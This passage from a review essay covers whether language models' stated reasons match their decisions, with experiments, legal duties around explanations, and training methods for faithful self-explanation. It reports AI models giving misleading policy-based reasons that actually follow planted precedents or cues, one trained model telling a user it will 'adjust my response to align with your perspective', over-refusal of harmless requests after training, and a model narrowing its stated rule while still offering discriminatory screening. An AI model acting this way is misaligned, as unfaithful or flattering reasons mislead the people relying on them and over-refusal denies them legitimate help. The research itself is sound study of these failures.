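Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy produced 9.1% excess flips in DeepSeek-V3.2. Restructuring the sentences produced 10.4% in Gemini 3 Flash, though that figure is less certain because the model often returned malformed replies. For GPT-5.4-mini, rewriting flipped 7 to 9% of verdicts, but rerunning flipped 6.8%, so most of its apparent sensitivity to wording was noise.

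In tests by Weng and colleagues, loosening the policy flipped several times as many verdicts as cosmetic rewrites did. This suggests that the models respond more strongly to real changes, although Weng and colleagues conclude that the two responses are comparable in strength. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model they tested, flipped 59% of its verdicts under the looser policy and had no excess flips after the cosmetic rewrites. They still rate it "fragile", partly because 31% of its flips came from clear cases under policies with the same meaning, but those flips look like ordinary variation between runs.

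A model can therefore follow the meaning of a rule fairly well when the rule is in the prompt. This is a good reason for a bank to give its assistant written criteria instead of relying on the policy the model states when asked.

### Reasons or past outcomes?

The bank might also add past decisions to the prompt to try to make new ones consistent. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, tested this on refund, warranty and similar requests under paraphrased versions of nine public policies. They chose 65 close calls and showed each one alongside three nearly identical cases with recorded outcomes. Changing only those outcomes from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points.

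In one example, a guest wants a refund from Airbnb because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. DeepSeek was given a record of three weaker complaints, such as one about a shower head that sprays slightly to one side. It approved the guest's request in none of six attempts when the record showed that those complaints had failed, and every time when it showed that they had succeeded.

DeepSeek justified one of those approvals by saying that the hot water was an advertised amenity that didn't function, which the policy covers. When it was instead given three stronger complaints without outcomes, such as one about having no running water, it denied the request every time and called the hot water problem a minor inconvenience, which the policy excludes. To the guest, either reason would look like a straightforward application of the policy.

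The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the 65 requests. Without any past cases, it approved 51.5%.

| Past cases shown | No outcome | Marked "approve" | Marked "deny" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker than the request | 58.5% | 76.7% | 32.1% |
| Stronger than the request | 34.6% | 40.0% | 6.4% |

Some of these results resemble a sensible use of precedent. A request should succeed if a weaker one did and fail if a stronger one did, and DeepSeek's decisions moved in the right direction in both situations. DeepSeek also gave little weight to the success of stronger requests, which doesn't show whether a weaker one should succeed. But its approvals fell from 58.5% to 32.1% when weaker requests had failed, even though those failures shouldn't count against a stronger one. The comparison is approximate because some past cases depended on a different part of the policy from the new request.

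The past cases contained facts and outcomes but no reasons, so reasons in the record can't have bound the model. On this evidence, past outcomes influenced it, even though it was instructed to apply the written criteria. When Yao and colleagues added a warning against relying on recorded decisions, changing the outcomes still moved approvals by 29 points. A warning that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect to 22 points.

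Yao and colleagues found that smaller Claude and GPT models tended to follow past outcomes, but they detected no such tendency in the larger Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol. The facts of past cases affected all six Claude and GPT models even when no outcomes were given. Approval rates were 13 to 41 percentage points lower when the models saw stronger cases than when they saw weaker ones, perhaps because a problem looks minor next to a much worse one.

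This matters for the loan applicant who returns in the spring with a debt ratio of 35%. The bank may add the earlier application to the new file so that the assistant can consider the reason it gave. The earlier application is nearly identical to the new one but has weaker facts and the outcome "deny", and that combination wrongly lowered DeepSeek's approval rate. If the bank's model behaves the same way, including the old refusal could make a second one more likely, even though the applicant has fixed the problem cited in the first. The bank could add the reason and the 35% target to the record, but it should test whether that helps before relying on it.

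## When a user is entitled to rely on a stated reason

People can have good reason to expect something that nobody owes them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours reportedly set their clocks by his afternoon walk, but he wouldn't have wronged them by staying at home. Similarly, if a chat assistant refuses to write a borderline letter half the time, a user who sends the same request in three new conversations has an 87.5% chance of getting the letter at least once, but has no grounds for complaint if all three are refused.

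The loan applicant may be entitled to rely on a stated reason even when it no longer predicts the bank's decision. Suppose the bank wrote that applicants qualify once their debt ratio is under 40%, and then replaced its model with a stricter one. An applicant who returns at 35% will probably be refused again, but the bank owes them something. Consistency tests can show how likely an outcome is, but whether the applicant has a claim to it depends on what the bank told them and what they did as a result.

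### Duties to people who rely on a statement

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), explains promises by the value of assurance. People want to be able to count on what others will do, and someone who deliberately gives them that confidence takes on a duty. Scanlon describes several related duties, and three of them bear on stated reasons:

- *Due care.* People must take care not to create reasonable but false expectations about what they will do, if they have good reason to think that others would lose significantly by relying on them.
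- *Loss prevention.* Someone who has created such an expectation, deliberately or carelessly, must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. A timely warning can be enough, and so can compensation.
- *Fidelity.* Someone who deliberately assures another person that they will do something, knowing that the person wants this assurance, must do it unless that person releases them or they have a special justification. Both sides must understand what is going on.

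The duty of fidelity requires keeping a promise even after giving a warning, and even if breaking it would cause no loss. For example, a bank that promised a loan at 35% owes it even to an applicant who would have paid off their credit cards anyway.

American courts apply a similar idea called promissory estoppel. A promise can bind without a contract if the promisor should have expected someone to act on it, that person did, and only enforcement would avoid injustice. The court may limit the remedy, such as to the money the person spent. English courts generally allow promissory estoppel only as a defence, so it wouldn't help an applicant who sues to get a loan.

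English administrative law gives people more protection against public bodies through the doctrine of legitimate expectation. In the *Coughlan* case (1999), a health authority had promised a severely disabled woman that a care home would be her home for life, and the Court of Appeal held that it could not close the home. To be protected, a promise must be clear, unambiguous and free of relevant qualifications. The doctrine doesn't bind a private bank, but it could matter if a benefits office used an assistant like the bank's.

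These rules differ in detail, but how they apply to a stated reason depends mostly on whether the speaker invited the hearer to rely on it, whether the hearer did so reasonably, and whether the hearer lost anything as a result.

### The loan, the letter and a disclaimer

"Declined because your debt ratio is 45%" explains a decision the bank has already made, so it is at most a weak invitation to act. Advice is a stronger one, because a lender that recommends a ratio of 35% intends the applicant to act on that figure. *From Explanation to Recommendation* argues that researchers should treat recourse as a problem of recommendation, not of explanation. If the applicant asks what they would have to change and the assistant answers "your debt ratio", that is also a recommendation, even though the refusal used almost the same words.

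It is harder to judge whether the applicant's reliance is reasonable. The applicant's confidence is weak evidence that it is, since explanations made Hong and Roth's volunteers much more confident but hardly improved their predictions. An applicant who sells a car because of two words in a refusal takes a risk that they might have reduced by asking the bank. But the applicant can't examine the model, while the bank can resubmit the file at 35% and check the result. The bank should therefore do most of the checking, especially if it knows that people act on its reasons.

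Paying off debt reduces what the applicant owes and saves interest, so it isn't a loss in itself. The loss is whatever the applicant gave up to pay it off quickly, such as a car sold for less than it was worth or a weekend shift that paid $4,000 a year.

The letter writer has a weaker claim. The assistant invites a reply when it points out that the request doesn't mention consent. A user who has consent can reasonably expect that reply to matter, but loses only a minute if it doesn't. On Brandom's account, the assistant still owes this user an answer that either defends its reason or withdraws it. Someone who spends two weeks getting written permission has more to lose. The company probably doesn't owe this person the letter unless it has told users that written permission is enough. But due care requires the company to stop its assistant from naming a condition that the company knows makes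 no difference.

Now suppose the bank adds a disclaimer to its refusal: "This explains today's decision only and is not an offer of credit." The applicant can no longer reasonably treat the reason as a promise. But the disclaimer doesn't excuse a false reason, because the bank is still claiming to explain today's decision. A general notice that AI can make mistakes is weaker still, since it doesn't help the applicant work out which statements to doubt.

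The table suggests what the bank would owe under different wordings if it declined the applicant again at 35%, with the rest of the file unchanged.

| What the bank told the applicant | What it owes after the second refusal |
|---|---|
| "Your debt ratio is 45%." | an explanation of why the lower ratio wasn't enough |
| "Your debt ratio is 45%. This explains today's decision only." | the same explanation, since the bank had promised nothing in either case |
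| "At 35% we would have approved you today." | an explanation, and perhaps compensation if the bank knew its criteria were about to change and gave no warning |
| "You will qualify once your ratio is under 40%." | the loan, or compensation if the bank has a strong reason not to lend |
| "You will qualify once your ratio is under 40%. AI can make mistakes." | probably the same, if the bank let its assistant make such offers |

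### Recourse and planning

Lenders may also have a more general reason to give people a way to reverse decisions, regardless of what they told a particular applicant. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, start from the fact that people make plans in which each step depends on the one before. Someone might take a training course to get a certificate, use the certificate to get a second job, and save the wages for a holiday. Starting the course would make no sense without some trust that it leads to the certificate.

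Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a well-paid job, and the job to support a family. Algorithms and bureaucracies now control many of these steps, so one refusal can upset the whole plan. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano conclude that people need to know in advance that they can generally get an unfavourable decision reversed. They compare this security to friendship, borrowing the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of a robust good. A friend favours you today and would still do so if circumstances changed. Recourse likewise benefits people who never use it, because they can plan without worrying that one refusal will ruin everything.

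They offer a second argument for readers who care more about dignity than benefits. Many Kantian philosophers base human dignity on the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life. People can exercise that capacity only if they understand the rules that constrain them, and one way to explain a rule is to say what would have produced a different result.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano expect the objection that recourse is a distraction. On this view, if losing one loan can lead to someone losing a job, the deeper problem is how precarious their life is, and a list of things to change adds to their burdens and invites others to blame them if they fail. They reply partly that society can work on both problems. They also point out that recourse already exists and is unequally distributed, since a wealthy person can pay a lawyer to get a parking ticket cancelled. This answers the charge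 of distraction better than the worry about blame, for which they propose a limit on how demanding advice may be. If even the easiest route is too onerous, as when a would-be pilot needs risky eye surgery, the institution should explain that instead of recommending the route.

Advice from different institutions can also conflict. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe an academic who fails to find a job. Research universities advise publishing more, while small teaching colleges advise spending the time on teaching. Each recommendation may be sound, but following one makes the other harder to follow, and no single employer can solve this by honoring the advice it gave.

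The planning argument supports honouring advice when the criteria change. Besides expiry dates, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest borrowing a principle from European criminal law called *lex mitior*, under which the milder rule applies. The bank would judge the returning applicant by the old criteria or the new ones, whichever were milder. If neither set were clearly milder, the applicant could choose.

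However, the argument supports having some dependable way to reverse important decisions, which doesn't require every stated reason to bind. A lender could instead publish a target or offer an appeals process. A lender that plainly tells an applicant it can't predict what would change its decision also leaves them able to plan, since they can apply elsewhere. The argument is much weaker for the letter, because few people's plans depend on getting one.

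### A company that answered for its chatbot

The law can require a stated reason to be true, to show people what to change or dispute, or to bind whoever gave it. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, directly applied the conditions for reliance, although it concerned a chatbot's statement about a policy, not a reason for a refusal.

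After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare within a week, but the airline refused.

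Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also found Moffatt's reliance reasonable, since customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another.

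The tribunal awarded damages for a careless false statement, but didn't order Air Canada to honour the policy that the chatbot had described. The law therefore required the airline to take reasonable care that what it said was true. But the tribunal calculated the loss as the difference between the full fares and the bereavement fares, or $650.88, so the airline paid roughly what the chatbot had offered.

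A loan applicant could make a similar argument if the bank's assistant carelessly gave a false reason and the applicant lost money by acting on it. The argument would be much weaker if the reason was true when given and the bank later changed its model. The Air Canada decision leaves the effect of disclaimers open, because the airline relied on terms in its contract but never produced them. Other courts don't have to follow the decision, because it came from a small-claims tribunal.

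A court in the American state of Georgia later gave disclaimers more weight. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), it rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false accusation that ChatGPT had generated, partly because OpenAI warned users about errors. But the journalist who received the accusation hadn't believed it, so the case is a poor guide to how courts would treat someone who did rely on a chatbot.

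### European rights to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The credit agency gave CK information that suggested very good credit, although its actual assessment had led to the refusal.

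The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", including why the two results differed. People must be able to understand the explanation well enough to contest the decision, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

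The Court added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in the data would have led to a different result, but it didn't require counterfactual explanations. A bank might satisfy the rule by telling the applicant that a ratio of 35% would have been enough, or by explaining its criteria in some other understandable way. Either explanation must be true and usable for contesting the decision, but it concerns a past result, so the judgment doesn't oblige the bank to approve a later application at 35%.

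Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in certain decisions and of the decision's main elements. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the duty falls on the organisation using the system, such as a bank, even when a person makes the final decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes, so the article covers them. The explanation must be understandable, and it is hardly meaningful unless it is also true, but the organisation doesn't have to set a target or promise anything about later applications.

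It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The original date was 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed many rules for high-risk systems. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which will apply to credit systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its date seems unchanged. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and a bank could argue that Article 86 covers no systems until those rules apply.

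### True reasons in American credit law

American lenders have a more specific duty under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the principal reasons for a denial to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders must disclose every principal reason, even one that would puzzle the applicant, such as the age of their car.

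If an automatic rule caused the denial, the lender must disclose the factor behind that rule. A bank that declines everyone with a high debt ratio and everyone with a short credit history should name both factors to an applicant who fails both rules. A statement that the denial was based on the lender's "internal standards or policies" is too vague to satisfy the regulation, as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*. The models in the mortgage audit that cited credit histories they had not been given would have failed the accuracy requirement.

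The duty to give usable reasons is much weaker, since a lender can name a factor without explaining how it affected the decision or giving the applicant a target to meet. The lender also doesn't have to approve an applicant who fixes the problem. Even when a lender makes a counteroffer, such as a smaller loan, the CFPB doesn't require it to keep the offer open for any particular length of time.

These requirements were still in force in late 2026. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, report that in 2025 the CFPB withdrew guidance from 2022 and 2023 on giving accurate reasons for decisions by complex algorithms. The underlying regulation didn't change. A new rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, removed the "effects test", under which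 a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results. Shanklin and colleagues note that this rule kept the duty to notify applicants.

### One notice, two tests

Even a lender that wants to give the true principal reasons has to decide what makes a reason "principal". Shanklin and colleagues prove that some of the many tests researchers use to judge whether an explanation is faithful can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test keeps only the cited features and checks whether the model's score stays about the same. Another removes them and checks whether the score falls. Shanklin and colleagues argue that both tests are about accuracy, but the first treats the cited features as sufficient for the result and the second treats them as necessary.

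The stated reason also depends on whom the bank compares the applicant with. Compared with people who barely pass the loan formula, the applicant lost the most points for time in the job and the fewest for the debt ratio. Compared with a strong customer who earns $60,000, has five years in the job and has a debt ratio of 20%, the applicant falls short by 1.0 point on income, 1.0 on time in the job and 2.5 on the debt ratio. A notice with only one reason would cite "length of employment" under the first comparison and "debt ratio" under the second. Shanklin and colleagues favour a comparison close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why the bank declined the applicant instead of approving them.

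Their main example concerns a method from researchers at Wells Fargo, an American bank. The method takes the difference between a declined applicant's risk score and an approved applicant's, divides it among the factors, and names those with the largest shares. Suppose late payments add 3 to the risk score and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of credit limits add 4 together but nothing separately, so the method assigns 2 to each.

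| Factor | Share of the risk score | Fall in the score if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit limits | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. It passes a test based on the largest shares of the score, but fails one based on which changes would help the applicant most. If the score had to fall by 4 for approval, reducing the use of credit limits would be enough by itself, but fixing either of the named problems alone would not. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use incorrectly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

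Naming the single changes that help most would miss both factors when either one is enough to trigger a penalty, because changing only one wouldn't remove it. This is the case for the applicant who fails both of the bank's fixed rules. The method based on shares would divide the penalty between the two factors and could name both.

Shanklin and colleagues connect these tests to the purposes of the notices. Lawmakers wanted to discourage discrimination by making lenders disclose the real basis of their decisions, and to help applicants correct errors and improve their applications. A ranking by shares might serve disclosure without helping applicants who want to know what to do. In this example, the lender could mostly avoid this problem by listing all four factors, which the CFPB's guidance allows, and adding that using less of their available credit would help applicants most.

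## Training models so that reasons and decisions match

When a language model's stated reasons don't match its decisions, developers can use training to change either one. Explanation training changes the reasons the model gives, and behaviour training changes its decisions.

Suppose the chat assistant says it will write letters in real people's voices if those people consent, but refuses 60 of every 100 requests that mention consent. Explanation training might replace the rule with "I usually decline to write in a real person's voice, even with consent." The user still wouldn't get the letter, but wouldn't waste two weeks getting written permission. Behaviour training would keep the rule and teach the assistant to write the letter when the request mentions consent.

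Behaviour training doesn't always favour the user. If the assistant claims to require consent but writes the letter for anyone who asks, behaviour training teaches it to refuse users who don't have consent, while explanation training teaches it to drop the claim and keep writing the letter for them. The person named in the letter would presumably prefer behaviour training.

### An early method that trained both at once

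In *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024) try to train models not to contradict their own explanations. For example, a model might say that sparrows can fly because all birds can fly, then say that penguins can't. The team had GPT-4 read a question with its explanation and write related questions whose answers should follow from the explanation. Claude 2 then answered those questions, with instructions to stay consistent with the first explanation, and the team trained Llama 2 13B, a small open model, on the results.

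They measured consistency by how often another model correctly predicted the later answers after reading the explanation. On the four datasets used in training, the rate rose from 66.7% to 73.3%. On seven other datasets, it rose from 76.1% to 79.4%.

The training sometimes changed the explanation and sometimes the answers. Before training, the model explained an answer about the series *The Flash* by claiming that TV shows are typically cancelled after three seasons. After training, it avoided such sweeping claims. On a question about which of two superhero films came first, the explanation hardly changed, but the model changed its answers to related questions, and consistency rose from 6% to 95%.

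Consistency and truth can also conflict. The paper's example of a consistent answer is that penguins can fly, because all birds can. Accuracy rose slightly in the main experiment, but when Llama 2 generated its own training data for one dataset, consistency improved by 4.4% and accuracy fell by 5.4%.

### Self-CTRL: choosing which side to change

*Self-CTRL* lets the developer choose the direction. The model states its rule for a kind of request and, separately, responds to a request of that kind. A function φ scores how well the stated rule fits the response, and training aims to

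*maximise E[ φ(rule, response) ],*

the average score over independently sampled rules and responses. A weight λ determines what the training changes:

*loss = λ × behaviour loss + (1 − λ) × explanation loss.*

At λ = 0 only the rules change, at λ = 1 only the responses, and at λ = 0.5 both. Each step of explanation training works as follows:

1. The model produces one reference response and a group of candidate rules.
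2. φ scores every candidate rule against that response.
3. The update makes rules that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

Behaviour training swaps the roles, scoring a group of candidate responses against one reference rule.

The researchers first tried explanation training on a task with exact answers. They taught Llama-3.1-8B to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads, but gave it the probabilities of only 50. It could produce flips for the other coins but was poor at reporting their biases. For 40 of those coins, they then rewarded reports that fitted the model's own flips. If the model produces *h* heads and *t* tails and reports a probability *p*, the score is

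*φ = [h log p + t log(1 − p)] / (h + t).*

If a coin lands heads 70 times and tails 30 times, a report of 0.7 scores −0.61, compared with −0.69 for 0.5 and −0.76 for 0.9. The training therefore pushes the model towards reporting 0.7, even if the coin was supposed to land heads 60% of the time.

The last ten coins tested whether the skill carried over. R² between the reported biases and the model's actual flips on these coins rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than reporting the average for every coin. A model trained on the true biases of the 40 training coins reached 0.62, so training the model on its own behaviour worked about as well as training it on the true biases.

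### Self-CTRL on refusals

Rules about refusals are harder to score. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe, in two or three sentences, what it would and wouldn't generate for a category of requests, and when. Eight copies of the same model then judged whether each response followed that rule. Four had instructions to favour an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, and four to reject one. A vague rule such as "be safe" should divide these judges more than a precise one.

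A model could also be perfectly consistent by promising to refuse everything and then doing so. So whenever the training changed behaviour, the researchers added a reward that penalised refusals the stated rule didn't call for, and mixed in ordinary examples of following instructions.

The model was trained on 756 requests and tested in several ways. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted the model's responses to 400 borderline requests, with and without seeing the model's stated rule. The first row of the table shows the normalised gain from seeing the rule. For the second row, Gemini wrote requests that the model would refuse if it followed the rule.

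| | Before training | Explanation training | Both | Behaviour training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in prediction from the stated rule | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.66 | −0.29 |
| Refused when the rule implied refusal | 36% | 92% | 91% | 62% |
| Attacks that obtained harmful content | 15% | a smaller drop | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 1% | 3% | 7% | 10% |

Explanation training made the rules far more useful for prediction, and behaviour training made the model safer. After behaviour training, the model also refused harmless requests ten times as often, about 30 of the 300 tested instead of three, though the paper calls this increase small.

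Some of the paper's examples also look like over-refusal. One user's family couldn't agree on holiday plans and wanted the assistant to make the final decision. Before training, the model chose a beach holiday in Hawaii, but after behaviour training it refused to choose for them. The trained model also refused to write harsh comebacks for a story about a bullied schoolgirl. In both cases, most or all of the judges found the refusal consistent with the stated rule.

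Explanation training has a different weakness: it can resolve a conflict by narrowing the model's stated rule while leaving a harmful response unchanged. In another example, a user asks the model to read university applicants' statements for "cultural fit" and to flag candidates from minority backgrounds who might struggle with the program's traditional values. Before training, the model offered to help, despite its stated rule against promoting discrimination. After explanation training, it still offered to help, but its rule now prohibited only things like suicide instructions, recipes for explosives and the locations of public figures' homes.

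The judges may also have been too lenient. In the holiday case, the category covered requests about the assistant's identity and human control over AI, but the rule after explanation training excluded instructions for hacking credit card systems. The judges were supposed to reject a rule on a different topic from the request, yet all eight accepted this one. The prediction test didn't depend on the judges. The reported figures imply that Gemini predicted about 73% of the borderline responses correctly without the explanation-trained rules and 95% with them.

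Gemini's accuracy in predicting the behaviour-trained model was 78.5% without the stated rule and about 72% with it. Training had made the model more predictable, but its stated rules were still misleading. The researchers suggest that the original rules were so vague that training responses to satisfy them mostly pushed the model towards generic good behaviour. A comparison run supports this explanation. It rewarded responses that a judge endorsed without seeing any stated rule, and it produced slightly better results on the second test than behaviour training did. This suggests that the behaviour-trained model improved largely without learning to follow the particular reasons it gave.

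The method also needs training requests that the model refuses as well as ones it accepts. Another small model, Qwen3-8B, complied with nearly all the training requests, so a vague rule and a precise one scored about the same, and training made its rules only slightly more useful for predicting its decisions. A company that wanted its assistant's rule about consent to be accurate would need requests with and without consent, including some the assistant accepts and some it refuses.

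### Counterfactual simulation training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train the chain of thought behind a particular answer, not a general rule. Their method has five steps:

1. *Make pairs of questions.* In one setting, the original question contains a planted cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the changed case leaves it out. In the other, a language model writes a related question, for example by replacing "most" with "least".
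2. *Answer both.* The model under training answers the original with a chain of thought, and also answers the changed case.
3. *Score the chain.* A second model reads the original question, chain and answer, and predicts the answer to the changed case. The chain passes if the prediction is right.
4. *Rewrite failures.* The model under training rewrites each failed chain, with up to ten attempts to produce one that passes.
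5. *Train.* The model learns to produce the chains that passed and to avoid those that failed. Steps 2 to 5 then repeat for up to six rounds.

Rewriting matters because a model may never produce a passing chain by itself. With rewriting, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b needed two hours to reach a score that took more than ten hours with ordinary reinforcement learning.

The training rewards a model for disclosing a cue's influence, not for resisting it. In one example, a woman who ate the last donut, which her husband was saving, asks whether this was morally unacceptable and adds that she thinks the answer is no. The model, gpt-oss-120b, answers no, but it answers yes if she leaves out her opinion. Before training, it called the act minor in its chain of thought. After training, it still answered no, but it wrote in its chain of thought that such acts are usually considered unacceptable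 and continued, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

Hase and Potts scored the planted-cue tests with a measure that combines how often the second model detects a cue's influence with how often it avoids false alarms. Training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by about 35 points. On questions about logical entailment, detection rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Asking for honest reasoning was much less effective. With the best of four prompts, Qwen3-235B scored 25 points below the trained version.

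On related questions without planted cues, prediction accuracy improved by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, even that gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from better chains of thought. The training was meant to change the model's explanations, but it slightly changed its behaviour.

The gains on planted cues carried over to new cues and, with a smaller model, to three other question sets. They mostly didn't carry over to cues that argue against an answer, such as a hidden comment marking an option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. This failure is more surprising because every question had two options, so evidence against one was evidence for the other. Hase and Potts point out that language models have had trouble with negation before. This weakness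 could matter for refusals, which often cite something missing, as when the chat assistant objects that a request doesn't mention consent.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

A more direct approach is to teach the model how its answers change when part of the input changes. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) recorded Qwen3-8B's answers to multiple-choice questions with and without hints. They trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the original model's answer, and what the new answer would be. The trained copy got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same records of Qwen's behaviour, reached 58.1%.

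*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) describes smaller-scale experiments in which a model explains a classification by naming a single word. For example, a model classifies the sentiment of "I hate waking up early" as negative. The researchers masked each word in turn to find the one that most affected the model's confidence, here "hate", and trained the model to name it. They counted an explanation as faithful if masking the named word changed the classification. Training raised the share of faithful explanations from 14.0% to 25.5% for a model with 13 billion parameters.

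Those figures are low partly because the training examples were imperfect. Masking even the most influential word changed only about 30% of the classifications, probably because other words in the sentence supported the same answer. Still, the training transferred to other kinds of explanation. A model that had learned to name the important word also became better at rewriting a sentence to reverse its own classification. Training on single words also helped when the model could name several. But the training didn't always help, and on news topics the smaller model's score for naming words fell from 24.8% to 19.9%.

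### Training on real conversations

Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the experiments from CHIVE, which edits real prompts to find out what causes unexpected behaviour. In each example, a model saw one of its own responses and a proposed edit to the prompt, and had to predict, yes or no, whether the edit would change the behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 examples and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000.

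Both models improved substantially on new conversations, including some from a different source, an automated tool that looks for risky behaviour. They performed almost as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that read the same conversations. They also improved on planted hints, which the training hadn't targeted. In one test, users stated an opinion before asking who was at fault in a dispute. Before this training, Qwen3-8B always said that removing the opinion would change its verdict. Afterwards, it gave that answer in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model gave that answer too rarely, recognising only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

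Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. When asked why it had reached its verdict in the same disputes, the trained Qwen3-8B cited the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where it had affected the verdict and 82% of those where it hadn't. The model had apparently learned to mention opinions whether or not they had made a difference. The larger model did better, and its accuracy across both hint tests rose from 59% to 68%.

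On real conversations, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate. The explanations contained confident claims about what specific edits would do, but the edits often did not have those effects. Strong predictors were already fairly accurate, so believing a wrong explanation could reduce their accuracy more.

Training data quality may explain part of the difference. The correct answer to each yes-or-no question came from an experiment, while the open-ended examples came from an investigating agent's written conclusions, which were less reliable. Similarly, training seems able to improve a model's answers when the loan applicant asks "Would I be approved at 35%?", but answers to "Why did you decline me?" are harder to improve.

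### Keeping explanations up to date

Training a model to explain itself also changes the model slightly, so it may learn to describe its old behaviour instead of its current behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested this by recording how Qwen3-8B behaved with and without a cue, and training it on those fixed records. The training minimised

*explanation error + λ × change in ordinary behaviour,*

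where the second term penalises the model for answering ordinary prompts differently from before.

The trained model's behaviour still drifted. When its old and new behaviour called for different explanations, it usually described the new behaviour, even though every training example described the old behaviour. It did so in 79% of such cases with hints, 82% with moral judgments and 63% with refusals. The refusal task resembles the letter case because the cue was the user's claimed role, such as fiction writer. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new.

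Guo and colleagues suggest that the model learns to use the same internal processing for its answers and explanations. When they swapped internal activations between prompts, the answers and explanations tended to shift together, with a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and 0.53 in the one trained without it.

The training records didn't have to be perfect. When the researchers replaced some correct explanations with random wrong ones, the effect persisted with 70% correct but collapsed at 60%. It also persisted when they trained Qwen on records of Llama's behaviour, which matched Qwen's on only 53% of examples, though Qwen's accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%. Systematic errors may be easier for a model to correct than random ones.

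Explanations also kept up with the model's decisions when the researchers trained it on other material at the same time, such as direct refusals of harmful requests. A company could therefore make an assistant stricter and have its explanations change to match without collecting new records, at least on a task like this one. It would still need to test the explanations, because at 63%, many explanations of refusals are still out of date.

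These results seem to favour training a model to explain itself over training a separate model to explain it. But Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage for self-prediction on real conversations, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews other negative evidence, including a finding that models predict their own sampling temperature no better than that of other models.

### How the methods compare

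The table compares the methods by what they reward, what they try to leave unchanged, and where the gains appeared beyond the training examples.

| Method | Rewards or teaches | Tries to leave unchanged | Reach of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | answers that fit earlier explanations | neither answers nor explanations | small gains on seven new datasets |
| *Self-CTRL*, explanation training | rules that fit responses | responses | new categories of request, but little gain for a model that rarely refuses |
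| *Self-CTRL*, behaviour training | responses that fit rules | rules | fewer harmful responses on a separate test, but more refusals of harmless requests |
| Hase and Potts | chains of thought that allow correct predictions | answers to the changed cases | new cues and datasets, but hardly any gain for cues against an answer |
| Li and colleagues | correct predictions of a hint's effect | the original model, since only a copy changes | new questions with the same kind of hint |
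| Doi and colleagues | naming or changing the most influential word | general abilities | longer explanations, other formats and some new tasks |
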